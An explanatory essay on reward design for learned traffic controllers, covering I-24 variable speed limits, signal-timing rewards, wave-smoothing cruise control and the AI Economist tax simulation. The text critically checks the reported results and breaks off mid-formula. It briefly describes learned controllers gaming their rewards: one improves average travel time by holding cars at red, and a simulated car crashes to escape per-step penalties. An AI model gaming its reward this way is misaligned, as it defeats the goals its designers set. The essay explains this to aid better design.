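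Variable speed limits change with the traffic, mainly to slow drivers before they reach a queue. A driver who comes upon stopped cars at 70 mph has to brake hard, and the driver behind may not react in time. With variable limits, both drivers pass signs for 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph first. NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes* reports that drivers who ignore the signs can get a ticket. A state official told the station the aim was to prevent secondary crashes, which happen in the queue behind an earlier incident.

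Highways have had such signs since the 1960s, and most follow hand-written rules. The I-24 signs did too when they went live on 20 June 2023. Their rules set a limit close to the speed of the slowest traffic nearby and raised it by 10 mph at each gantry further back.

### What each gantry observes and chooses

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, set out the learning method. Each gantry is a separate agent, but all the agents share one policy. An agent receives five numbers:

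- the traffic speed at its own roadside sensor
- the occupancy there, which is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
- the speed and the occupancy at the next gantry upstream, which drivers reach earlier
- the limit just chosen by the next gantry downstream, which drivers reach later

Each gantry's agent chooses a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. On I-24 the agents do this every 30 seconds, starting with the gantry farthest downstream and working back, so each agent can take into account the limit drivers will see next. An agent can't observe a queue two miles ahead, so information about the queue reaches it only through the limits set at the gantries in between.

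### A reward without crashes or throughput

The reward for each agent is

r = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

Adaptability is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is 0.

Safety compares the agent's limit with the next one downstream. If the agent's limit is more than 10 mph higher, the term is

−2 × (own limit − next limit) ÷ 10

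The term is positive when the agent posts 50 before a sign showing 40, 60 before a 50, or 70 before a 60 or 70. It is 0 when the agent posts 30 or 40 and the next sign shows 30, and for the last gantry, which has no sign after it.

Mobility depends on the traffic speed v, capped at 70 mph:

(exp(v ÷ 70) − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

This gives 1 at 70 mph, 0.61 at 50 and 0.31 at 30.

Adaptability matters most even though it has the smallest weight. Posting 50 in a queue subtracts 0.2 × 10 = 2 points from the reward, while posting 70 before a 50 subtracts 1.2 and mobility can add at most 0.5. The policy therefore learns first to recognise a queue and post 30. Zhang and colleagues found the weights by trial, and also found that purely local rewards worked better than an earlier mix of local and road-wide ones.

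The formula includes neither crashes, which are too rare to be a good training signal, nor throughput, the number of vehicles that get through per hour. The safety term scores only the pattern of the signs, so it is the same whether drivers slow down or ignore the signs. The mobility term is the average speed at one point, so an almost empty road earns the maximum, and a busy road that carries far more people at 50 mph earns less.

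### From eight simulated gantries to 67 real ones

The team trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial simulator that models individual vehicles. Eight agents set speed limits on part of a seven-mile road, just upstream of a busy on-ramp. Traffic was heavy enough in the first simulated hour to form a queue, then fell by half in the second so the queue could clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, but each also slowed some of the others. Training took about 12.5 hours on one desktop computer.

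Because the agents share a policy and need only local readings, Zhang and colleagues could then copy it to 34 gantries on a simulated 17-mile stretch of I-24 without retraining. They compared it with the older rules and with a fixed limit of 70 mph:

| Drivers who obey the signs | Longest queue, older rules | Longest queue, learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (heavier traffic, two bottlenecks) | 1.5 times the fixed-limit queue | 1.3 times |
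| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100% | 7.4 times | 4.1 times |

Both controllers cut the variation in speed along the road, which the simulation used as a proxy for crash risk, by more than half, but the learned policy produced shorter queues than the older rules. The paper's headline figure, a 58.6% improvement in mobility over the rules, comes from the scenario with 50% compliance. With 5% compliance, which is closer to what the team expected on I-24, the improvement was 14%.

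Queues were also longer under both controllers than with no control. On many real roads, a bottleneck lets fewer vehicles through once a queue has formed, so slowing traffic before then can improve the flow. The simulation left this effect out, so lower limits could only add delay. It also left out the queues that would have formed after the crashes the controllers prevented.

The next stage was open-loop testing, in which the policy received live sensor readings but the signs did not display the limits it chose. One January morning it chose lower limits behind a queue that formed after a crash, although its training had included no crashes. This kind of test can show whether the choices look sensible, but not how drivers would respond.

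After the launch in March, each new software version still went through about a month of testing on live data, then acceptance tests with the state. There had been 16 releases by December 2024. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) describes the wider system as now learning from real-world data, but Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in the simulator and report no further training on the road.

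### From the policy's choice to the posted limit

US sign standards allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next when traffic is slowing. The safety reward encourages compliance but can't guarantee it, and the policy sometimes broke the rule in simulation. So before the policy chooses a limit, an action mask removes any option more than 10 mph above the next limit downstream.

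Three safety guards can then change the choice:

- **Speed matching** keeps the limit near the actual traffic speed. If the policy chooses 30, the guard rounds the traffic speed up to the next multiple of 10 and posts that, or the next gantry's limit plus 10 if that is lower. If the policy chooses 70 on a crowded road, the guard posts the rounded-up traffic speed. The result always stays between 30 and 70, and choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass unchanged.
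- **The maximum limit** caps the result at the legal limit for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph at some gantries. Operators can lower it further, for example during roadworks.
- **Debounce** removes isolated high limits. If one sign shows more than both its neighbours, the guard lowers it to the higher of the two.

Suppose that drivers pass gantries C, B and A in that order, and that the legal maximum at all three is 55 mph. The software starts with A:

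| Gantry | Traffic speed | Policy's choice | After speed matching | After maximum limit | After debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 58 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 33 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Because A chose 50, the mask removes 70 from B's options, and B chooses 60. At C, the guard rounds 33 mph up to 40. The maximum limit then lowers B to 55, which is still higher than both neighbours, so debounce lowers it to 50. Drivers see 40, 50 and 50 at C, B and A, instead of 30, 60 and 50. An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), gives a debounce formula that takes the lower neighbour, which would have set B to 40.

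Gantry C also shows a conflict between the reward and a guard. In training, the reward penalized the policy for showing anything other than 30 when traffic moved at 35 mph or less. On the road, the speed-matching guard changes 30 to 40 whenever traffic is between 30 and 35 mph, overriding what the policy learned.

### What speed matching ruled out

Dense traffic often moves in stop-and-go waves. One driver brakes, the next brakes a little harder, and a band of stopped cars travels backwards along the road. A variable limit can sometimes dissolve such a wave by slowing the cars well behind it, so that fewer arrive while those at the front drive away. Zhang and colleagues cite an algorithm based on this theory that resolved nearly 80% of waves when it was active on a Dutch highway. (A separate test on I-24 tried to smooth waves with 100 automated cars.)

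This strategy means posting a low limit where traffic is still moving freely. Suppose traffic approaches a gantry at 62 mph, the next sign shows 60, and the policy chooses 30 to hold cars back. Speed matching would post 70. The guard would allow a choice of 40, but Nashville's traffic management centre requires limits to stay close to actual speeds everywhere. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents "more exotic wave dissipation designs" but say it makes the limits easier to justify to drivers.

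That is a reasonable trade-off, since drivers may stop trusting a sign that shows 30 on an open road. But it means the learned policy does much the same thing as the older rules. Both find the queue, post 30 there and lower the limits in steps on the approach. Any advantage has to come from doing this sooner or more accurately.

### How often the policy's choice stood

In its first six months the system made about 34 million decisions. Zhang and colleagues counted how many reached the signs without a change by any of the three guards:

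| | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All gantries, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Without gantries that have lower legal limits, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Without those gantries, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

Six gantries in each direction have a legal maximum below 70 mph. The shared policy doesn't account for this, so it sets 70 there whenever the road is clear, and the guard lowers it. These corrections are harmless, and it is fair to exclude them when judging how the policy handles traffic.

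The resulting 98% still overstates the policy's performance, because traffic flows freely for much of the day and almost any controller would then post 70. The peak-hour figures are more informative. During those hours, the guards changed about one eastbound decision in seven, mostly through speed matching. The count also treats the mask as part of the policy, so cases where the mask removed the policy's preferred limit don't count as changes.

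CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* repeats the 98% figure and reports 70 million decisions in the first year, affecting 55 million trips.

### Did drivers get the right warning?

Zhang and colleagues tested the warnings on a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They used the camera data to calculate the paths of virtual cars. If a car slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the car passed it. A warning was false if the gantry showed 30 but the car stayed above 40 mph until the next one.

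The test covered 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The learned controller ran the signs, while the older rules received the same radar readings and recorded what they would have posted:

| Controller | Input | Evaluated with | Slowdowns with a correct warning | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | radar | radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | radar | cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rules | radar | cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
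| Learned | cameras | cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned controller missed 11.4% of slowdowns, while the old rule-based controller missed 25.6%. Both had almost the same rate of false warnings. This is the clearest evidence that the learned controller was an improvement, although the comparison used traffic that the old controller had not influenced.

The first row shows how easily coarse data can inflate such a result. The roadside radars report 30-second averages for each lane, and the controller receives figures averaged over 90 seconds and all lanes. A short slowdown can disappear in the averaging. An evaluation based on the same radars also misses the slowdown, so it doesn't count the missing warning as a mistake. With radar data the controller seems to miss 2% of slowdowns, but the cameras show that it misses nearly six times as many. Giving the controller camera data as input also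 raised its score by 5.4 percentage points, with no change to the policy.

The learned controller also reacted faster to unexpected queues, taking less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules. Part of this gap may not be due to learning, because the rules take effect only after slow traffic has persisted for some time, and engineers can shorten that delay by hand. The traffic management centre typically logged the same incidents more than nine minutes after they began. Some of its staff now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as an alarm and check the nearest camera.

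A correct speed limit helps only if drivers respond to it. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found almost complete compliance in the slow lane and much less in the fast lane, particularly among morning commuters heading into Nashville. Their data come mostly from the months before the learned controller took over.

### Did crashes fall?

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the variable limits cut the crash rate by 26% and secondary crashes by 50%. The results in the paper's own table are different. The table compares the year before the signs went live with the year after, and splits crashes by whether the nearest sign was active, meaning it showed a limit below its maximum. For the earlier year, Zhang and colleagues ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

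| | Crashes per month before | Crashes per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limits inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% figure may come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise, assuming that crashes would otherwise have risen at active signs too. The state's final report uses the same counts but gives only the 14% fall.

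Even the 14% is uncertain, because crashes were counted per month rather than per hour of active limits. If the signs were active for fewer hours in the second year than the reconstruction assumed for the first, some crashes would move from the first row to the second without any change in safety. The two changes are almost the same size (2.6 fewer and 2.9 more), as such a shift would produce. But traffic on I-24 grew by 6.6%, and crashes rose by about 19% and 9% on two nearby highways, so a flat total could still be an improvement.

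These figures can't show what learning added, because the learned controller ran the signs for only the last 104 days of the "after" year (20 June 2023 to 19 June 2024). The older rules ran them for the other 72% of the year.

The Tennessee Department of Transportation also compared three phases with the same months of earlier years:

| Phase | Controller | Primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
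| June–September 2023 | rules | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023–February 2024 | rules | −1% | 0% |
| March–December 2024 | learned | −16% | −23% |

The fall in rear-end crashes under the learned controller is encouraging, because the signs should prevent these crashes. But the rules had done almost as well in their first summer, so the season or the baseline may matter more than the algorithm. Over about five months, the police database also contained only 45% of the crashes that the cameras detected, so a modest change in reporting could look like a change in safety.

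The state never switched the system off for a test, because it didn't want to deprive drivers of a possible benefit. It could instead have alternated the learned controller with the older rules, as Luo and colleagues did in their chiller plants, and drivers would still have had warnings every day. But with roughly 700 rear-end crashes a year, that test would take at least two years to detect a 10% difference between the controllers.

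### Independent results and the 2026 summaries

Gu and Han, at the University of Tennessee, used other Nashville highways to estimate how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. They compared two years before the launch with two years after it and found 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes than expected. They did not measure the effects of the two algorithms separately.

Their yearly counts of secondary crashes are much less favourable than the 50% cut. The count fell 20% over almost the same period, from 97 in the year before the signs to 78 in the year after. It rose to 96 the following year, the first full year after the learned controller's launch. Traffic was growing and the counts are small, so the rise doesn't show that the learned controller did worse than the rules, but it does make a lasting 50% reduction hard to believe.

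Gu and Han also found that peak-hour congestion began 20–30 minutes earlier after the signs went live and lasted 30–60 minutes longer. The typical westbound delay at peak times rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile. More traffic explains some of this, but they think the system's cautious settings probably contributed. That would fit the longer queues in the simulator.

The state estimates that the whole road project, including the signs and sensors, yields $4.98 of benefit for every dollar spent, while Gu and Han estimate $1.13. The gap comes partly from different lifespans and discount rates, and partly from how fatal crashes were counted. Preventing one fatal crash per year accounts for 44% of the state's estimated crash savings. Gu and Han left fatal crashes out because there were too few to support a conclusion.

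Federal summaries published in July 2026 add no new measurements and oversimplify the results. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with the 14% fall, although the rules controlled the signs for most of that year. A second summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), attributes to Gu and Han the finding that crashes fell 18.1% overall.

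The 18.1% fall in Gu and Han's report covers only serious-injury crashes, and it is doubtful. Their table lists 34 such crashes after the launch, while the model predicted 29.3, which would be an increase. The 18.1% is correct only if the true count was 24. With either count, the fall across all their categories is about 6%.

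## What should traffic lights and automated cars be rewarded for?

Cities usually want traffic lights to shorten journeys, so researchers often judge a learned controller by average travel time. This measure makes a poor reward, though, because a trip's length isn't known until it ends, perhaps ten minutes and dozens of signal changes after the decision that delayed it. The average also leaves out drivers who haven't arrived, so a controller can improve it by holding some cars at red until the measurement stops.

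Designers therefore use quantities that they can measure at every step:

| Reward | What the controller receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Queue length | minus the number of stopped cars |
| Waiting time | minus the total time that cars now at the junction have waited so far |
| Change in waiting time | the fall in that total since the last step |
| Delay | minus the time lost compared with driving on an empty road |
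| Throughput | the number of cars that get through |
| Pressure | minus the difference between the cars waiting to enter each street and the cars already in it |
| Emissions | minus the estimated CO₂ |

Some of these add up to the original goal. If the controller loses one point per second for every car in the area, a car that takes 90 seconds subtracts 90 points, so the total points lost over the whole run equal total travel time. Adding up queue length in the same way gives the total time that cars spend stopped.

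Pressure is the number of cars waiting to enter a street minus the number already on it. Using it makes a controller less likely to release cars into a full street. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to enter a street that already has 10 on it, and 8 are waiting to enter an empty one. A controller that serves the longest queue releases the 12, but one that uses pressure releases the 8, because 8 − 0 = 8 is greater than 12 − 10 = 2.

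### A side street that never gets a green light

Suppose that 20 cars arrive on a main road every half-minute of the rush hour, and a green light lets exactly 20 through. Four cars are waiting on a side street, and no others come. Every half-minute the controller chooses which road gets the green. (The example ignores the seconds lost when the lights change.)

| | Cars through in an hour | Total waiting time after 5 minutes | Total waiting time after an hour |
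|---|---|---|---|
| Main road always green | 2,400 | 1,200 s | 14,400 s |
| Side street gets the first half-minute | 2,384 | 300 s | 300 s |

A throughput reward favours the first row, so the four drivers wait until the rush hour ends. A waiting-time reward favours the second, where the main road has a queue of 20 cars that never clears. But each car leaves the queue after half a minute, so the total waiting time stays at 300 seconds.

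The queue-length reward doesn't help the side street, because 4 stopped cars score better than 20. Minimizing total delay doesn't help either. Trapping four drivers for an hour adds four hours of delay, while letting them go delays 2,400 drivers by half a minute each, which adds 20 hours. The waiting-time reward favors letting them go, because at every step it penalizes a car again for all the time it has waited so far. A wait of T seconds therefore adds about T²/2 to the penalty, so a ten-minute wait is penalized 400 times as heavily as a half-minute one. Like adding up the square roots of incomes, this gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

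A throughput reward does less harm on a road with spare capacity, because cars held back on the main road can get through later. A controller that plans only a step or two ahead could still neglect the side street.

### Rewarding movement to cut emissions

Rewards based on queues and delay can make lights switch so often that cars keep stopping and starting, which wastes fuel. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, propose rewarding movement instead:

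r = (1 ÷ M) × Σ (mass × speed)

where M is the number of vehicles near the junction. In the main test every vehicle has a mass of 1, so the reward is simply the average speed. They trained the same algorithm with four different rewards at one simulated junction, and also tested rules that involve no learning. Each figure is an average over three runs:

| Controller | Waiting time (s) | Cars in queue | Cars through | Travel time (s) | CO₂ (kg) |
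|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-time reward | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Queue-length reward | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| Change-in-waiting reward | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 | 16.2 |
| Momentum reward | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 | 14.3 |
| Pressure rule, no learning | 323.6 | 58.1 | 348 | 26.5 | 22.4 |

The momentum reward cut CO₂ by 49% relative to the waiting-time reward, a result Mundane and colleagues highlight, but the waiting-time reward plainly failed. The cut was 12% relative to the change-in-waiting reward, under which emissions had a standard deviation of about 11% between runs. The pressure rule is also a doubtful baseline, because its throughput had a standard deviation of 201 cars, so it probably jammed in some runs and worked in others.

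The waiting-time reward has the shortest average travel time in the table but also the longest queue, presumably because the average covers only the 381 cars that got through.

Its failure is odd, because the change-in-waiting reward is nearly the same objective. With a discount factor γ, the changes in waiting time add up to

a constant − (1 − γ) × (discounted sum of waiting times)

so over a long run the two rewards rank policies in the same order. The gap between 320 seconds and 4 therefore probably comes from the training. A fall in waiting time shows promptly that the last decision helped, while the total mostly reflects decisions made long before.

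The momentum reward has no term that grows while a driver waits, so it would leave the four cars waiting on the side street. In a second test with realistic masses, a 12-tonne bus counted as eight cars and a motorcycle as about an eighth of a car, regardless of how many people were on board. Emissions were 12.5 kg with the momentum reward and 12.8 kg with the change-in-waiting reward, a difference far smaller than the spread of the results.

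### Comparing with what cities already use

A fixed-time signal repeats a set plan whatever the traffic. An actuated signal uses detectors to extend a green or end it early. Among adaptive systems, SCOOT and SCATS continuously adjust the timings of groups of junctions, and MOVA adjusts single junctions. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues object that many RL papers compare their controllers only with fixed timing, although actuated control is normal practice. Nearly all earlier studies also simplified the signal plans, according to *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

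The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a junction in Kuwait using real hourly traffic counts. The reward combined three measures:

r = 0.3 × cars through − 0.3 × queue − 0.3 × (waiting time ÷ 10)

The learned controller cut delay by 46% compared with fixed timing and by 34% compared with actuated control. If drivers lose 100 seconds each under fixed timing, they lose 54 under the learned controller and about 82 under the actuated one, so a simple rule already saves about 18 of those 46 seconds. That rule was also cruder than ordinary actuated control, which can end a green as soon as cars stop coming. The rule instead set each green at 15 seconds plus up to 45 more, depending on the length of the queue.

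Kwesiga and colleagues used a stronger baseline, an actuated signal whose timings they optimised separately for each traffic pattern. Their reward is minus the total delay of all cars at the junction, divided by 300 seconds to keep the numbers small. At one simulated junction, the learned controller cut average delay by 11–32%, depending on the direction of travel.

Kwesiga and colleagues then tested their controller on traffic patterns not used in training. A version trained on one pattern did worse than actuated control for two eastbound movements when the traffic was very different from that pattern. A version trained on three patterns still did better than actuated control for most movements, but slightly worse for two left turns that only 60 cars an hour used. They explain that a reward for total delay may give movements with so few cars less priority, which is a mild version of the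 side-street problem.

The comparison still favours the learned controller in one respect, because it receives the number of cars in every lane, and ordinary actuated control doesn't use such detailed counts. The tests also cover only traffic between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. In lighter traffic the minimum green times largely determine the timings, and in heavier traffic both controllers behave much like a fixed plan. None of these three 2026 studies compares RL with SCOOT, SCATS or MOVA.

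### Minimum greens and pedestrians

A real signal must hold each green for a minimum time, then show yellow and red long enough for the junction to clear. It must also never give crossing streams of traffic a green at the same time. Kwesiga and colleagues enforce these rules with action masking. Their controller chooses the next pair of movements from eight compatible pairs, and the mask removes any pair that the signal can't switch to yet. Alsaqabi's controller has less freedom because the order of the greens is fixed, and it chooses only how long each one lasts, from 15 to 60 seconds.

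Mundane and colleagues allow greens as short as 5 seconds. That may be enough for a few cars, but a pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover only 6 metres. The signal plans in all three simulations serve only vehicles. If designers added a pedestrian phase without changing the reward, the controller would be penalised for using it, since stopping 30 cars for 20 seconds adds 600 seconds of waiting with no offsetting reward. Designers would need to make the phase compulsory or include pedestrians' waiting time in the reward.

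Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, which ran until December 2025, planned a separate safety controller to guarantee that a learned policy follows such rules. Its test site was a simulated street in Bremerhaven, Germany.

### Trials on real streets

The best-documented street trials are British. VivaCity, a company that makes camera-based traffic sensors, describes its signal controller as RL in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. Stone (2020) reported the controller's Manchester launch in *Manchester, UK, rolls out first ever AI-controlled smart intersections with Vivacity Labs*. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public programme for digital infrastructure, says four years of trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester ended with a 23% cut in journey times at one junction in Salford in 2021, but doesn't say which controller was the baseline.

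Cambridge provided a harder test. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021) lists one junction running MOVA and a busy area running SCOOT. The pilot was meant to measure waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists as well as journey times for buses and other traffic. VivaCity's chief executive later said that journey times for motor traffic were similar under VivaCity's system and a recalibrated MOVA. Connecting Cambridgeshire agrees that the two managed congestion equally well. It also reports "significant benefits" for walking and cycling but gives no figures.

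Those benefits may come more from the cameras than from RL, because the cameras detect pedestrians and cyclists better than conventional equipment does. VivaCity's summary of the external evaluation is mostly about the accuracy of its sensors. In simulation, the company had reported 45% less waiting than under actuated control, but its RL system showed no such advantage over a well-tuned MOVA system on a real street. This supports the complaint about weak baselines.

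Fraunhofer's *Traffic lights controlled using artificial intelligence* describes a trial in Lemgo, Germany, as the first real-world test of deep RL for traffic lights, although the Manchester launch came more than a year earlier. The 10–15% improvement quoted for Lemgo came from computer simulations, according to carsales' *Clever AI-controlled traffic lights trialled* (2022).

### A hundred cars in the rush hour

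Researchers have also tried to improve traffic by controlling some of the cars. In November 2022 they put learned cruise control in 100 Nissan Rogues on I-24 near Nashville, which later got learned speed limits too. People steered while the software influenced the speed. The aim was to smooth stop-and-go waves and so reduce fuel use across all traffic, including cars without the software.

An automated car can weaken a wave by leaving a gap. When the driver ahead brakes hard, the automated car slows gently and uses up the gap, so the cars behind it may not need to stop. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, describe five versions of the controller, each with a different reward:

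| Version | Reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minus the car's own fuel use and squared acceleration | cars crashed to avoid further penalties, and left large gaps |
| 2 | adds 1 point per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | crashes continued, and fuel economy usually got worse |
| 3 | counts the fuel used by the car and the 24 behind it | no crashes, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
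| 4 | adds a small penalty that grows with the gap | reasonable gaps |
| 5, used on the road | replaces that penalty with one for departing from a target speed | reasonable gaps |

In version 1 every step carries a penalty, so ending the run early can raise the total reward. If the penalty is 0.1 points per step, a full run of 500 steps loses 50 points, while a run that crashes on the tenth step loses 1. The extra point in version 2 was presumably meant to fix this. Version 2 also showed the weakness of a local reward, because even when the automated car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not.

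A reward for saving fuel can favour driving slowly, and Jang and colleagues note that a car would minimise energy use by stopping. In simulated free-flowing traffic, one trained network cut fuel use per mile by 25%, but average speed fell from 72 to 52 mph. The team therefore used that network only below 60 mph and a second one at higher speeds.

### Training on recorded drives

The team recorded real drives on I-24 and replayed each one as the movement of a lead car, followed by one automated car and 24 simulated human drivers. This avoided the need for a detailed simulator of the whole highway. A standard formula controlled the simulated drivers, with settings that let small disturbances grow into traffic waves.

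*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the controller that controlled acceleration directly. It was trained on four recordings and tested on six others. With 4% of the cars automated, miles per gallon rose by 4–20%, or by 6–15% when other drivers could change lanes and fill the gaps. In the recording with the most stop-and-go traffic, the controller also reduced throughput by 5%.

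Jang and colleagues tested the version of the controller used on the road in three kinds of simulated traffic, again with 4% of cars automated. Compared with ordinary driving, traffic used 17–23% less fuel per mile in a stop-and-go wave, about 3% less at a bottleneck, and no less when it was flowing freely. These figures depend on how closely the formula matches real drivers, because the controller can save more fuel when the simulated waves are stronger.

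### Limits on following distance

In the version that controlled acceleration, a safety guard made the car brake if it could reach the car ahead within six seconds. The calculation exaggerated the automated car's own speed, so that it would keep a gap even when both cars were moving equally fast:

minimum gap = 6 × (own speed × 34/30 + 1 − speed of car ahead)

With both cars at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the minimum gap is 30 metres, or one second of driving. A second guard made the car accelerate if the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever was longer. At the same speed, the maximum gap is 180 metres. The reward included a penalty whenever the gap was outside these limits, to train the policy not to rely on the guards.

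On the road, the network adjusted the car's factory-fitted cruise control instead of controlling the brakes or engine directly. It set the maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), and the cruise control used its own sensors to keep its distance. After feedback from drivers, the team also kept the speed setting between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent speed, and always between 20 and 73 mph. Working through the cruise control made the controller less flexible, but it kept the manufacturer's safety features and allowed the team to use nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

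### Did the cars save fuel?

The learned controller ran on most of the cars for only three mornings. On Wednesday, the server that supplied target speeds was offline for about ten minutes, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Only Friday had no recorded problems.

Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic, and the team estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration, and from the slope of the road. Jang and colleagues say they couldn't measure the total saving because they didn't know how much fuel the same traffic would have used without the automated cars. Traffic varied too much between days for a simple comparison, and bad weather may have affected Tuesday, the only day with no automated cars running.

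They instead compared vehicles at different distances behind the nearest automated car. Those close behind had steadier speeds and burned less fuel per second. In Friday's slower traffic, a measure of how widely speeds and accelerations varied was 29% smaller within 300 metres of an automated car than at 300 to 600 metres. The automated cars could have caused this by smoothing traffic, but it could also be an effect of traffic density. Automated cars are closer together in dense traffic, so vehicles near one are more likely to be in a slow-moving queue anyway.

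The fuel figures are also weak because they measure fuel burned per second, and vehicles near the automated cars drove more slowly. A car that burns 1.0 gram of fuel per second at 10 metres per second uses 100 grams per kilometre. At 8 metres per second and 0.9 grams per second, it uses 112.5 grams per kilometre. A drop in fuel burned per second therefore doesn't show that anyone used less fuel per trip. Jang and colleagues call their field findings preliminary, and the 9% energy saving in their conclusion comes from simulation.

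## Can a learned planner find better taxes in a simulated economy?

When a government takes more of each extra dollar people earn, some work less or rearrange their earnings, so the government can't judge a new tax by applying it to last year's incomes. To study this problem, researchers at Salesforce and Harvard built the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which workers learn how to earn money while a planner learns how to tax them. Apart from one experiment with paid participants, all the evidence comes from simulation, and the researchers say their results aren't ready for use as real-world policy.

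*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) and its 2022 journal version describe different experiments, so figures from one don't apply to the other.

### Wood, stone and houses

The workers live on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where wood and stone appear at random in certain places. A worker can walk, gather materials, trade them for coins, or use one unit each of wood and stone to build a house. The builder earns between 10 and 30 coins per house, depending on their fixed skill. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

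Workers want coins but dislike labour:

utility = (C^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins after tax, L is the labour done so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. The reward at each step is the change in utility. A preprint of the journal version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), sets η to 0.23. Building a house takes 2.1 units of labour, moving or gathering takes 0.21, and trading takes 0.05. Before labour is subtracted, a house that pays 20 coins adds 6.8 to the utility of a worker with 100 coins, but only 4.1 for a worker with 1,000.

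Workers with low building skill learn to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learn to buy materials and build, even though nobody assigns them these jobs.

### Seven brackets and an equal share

The planner taxes each year's income in seven brackets, which start at 0, 9.7, 39.5, 84.2, 160.7, 204.1 and 510.3 coins. These are the US federal brackets for single filers in 2019 (the 2020 paper labels them 2018), with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate applies only to the income within its bracket. Under the US rates, which rise from 10% to 37%, a worker who earns 100 coins owes about 18.

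At the start of each year, the planner sets each tax rate to a multiple of 5% between 0 and 100%, so there are about 1.8 billion possible schedules. It can observe workers' coins, materials and past incomes, but not their skills. At the end of the year, the simulator collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

In such a small economy, the equal shares weaken the tax. With four workers, each gets back a quarter of their own payment, so a 100% rate takes a net 75%, compared with 99% if there were a hundred workers. Suppose the worker with 1,000 coins faces a 75% rate on the 20-coin house. The worker keeps 5 coins and gets back 3.75 of the 15 paid in tax. Those 8.75 coins add about 1.8 to utility, which is less than the utility lost to the labour of building, so the worker stops building.

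### Two definitions of welfare

The first objective multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality comes from the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Cᵢ − Cⱼ| ÷ (2N × Σᵢ Cᵢ)

equality = 1 − Gini × N ÷ (N − 1)

welfare = equality × Σᵢ Cᵢ

Here N is the number of workers. The second objective is an average of their utilities, weighted towards those with the fewest coins:

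welfare = Σᵢ wᵢ × utilityᵢ, where wᵢ = (1 ÷ Cᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ (1 ÷ Cⱼ)

The two can disagree. Suppose that four workers have each done 10 units of labour, and that two tax schedules would leave them with these coins:

| | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins after tax and redistribution | 20, 100, 100, 180 | 40, 60, 80, 180 |
| Productivity | 400 | 360 |
| Equality | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Equality × productivity | **240** | 213 |
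| Weighted utility | 14.5 | **21.0** |

A wins on the first objective and B on the second, although the poorest worker has twice as much under B. With four workers, the first objective simplifies to

2 × poorest + 4/3 × second + 2/3 × third + 0 × richest

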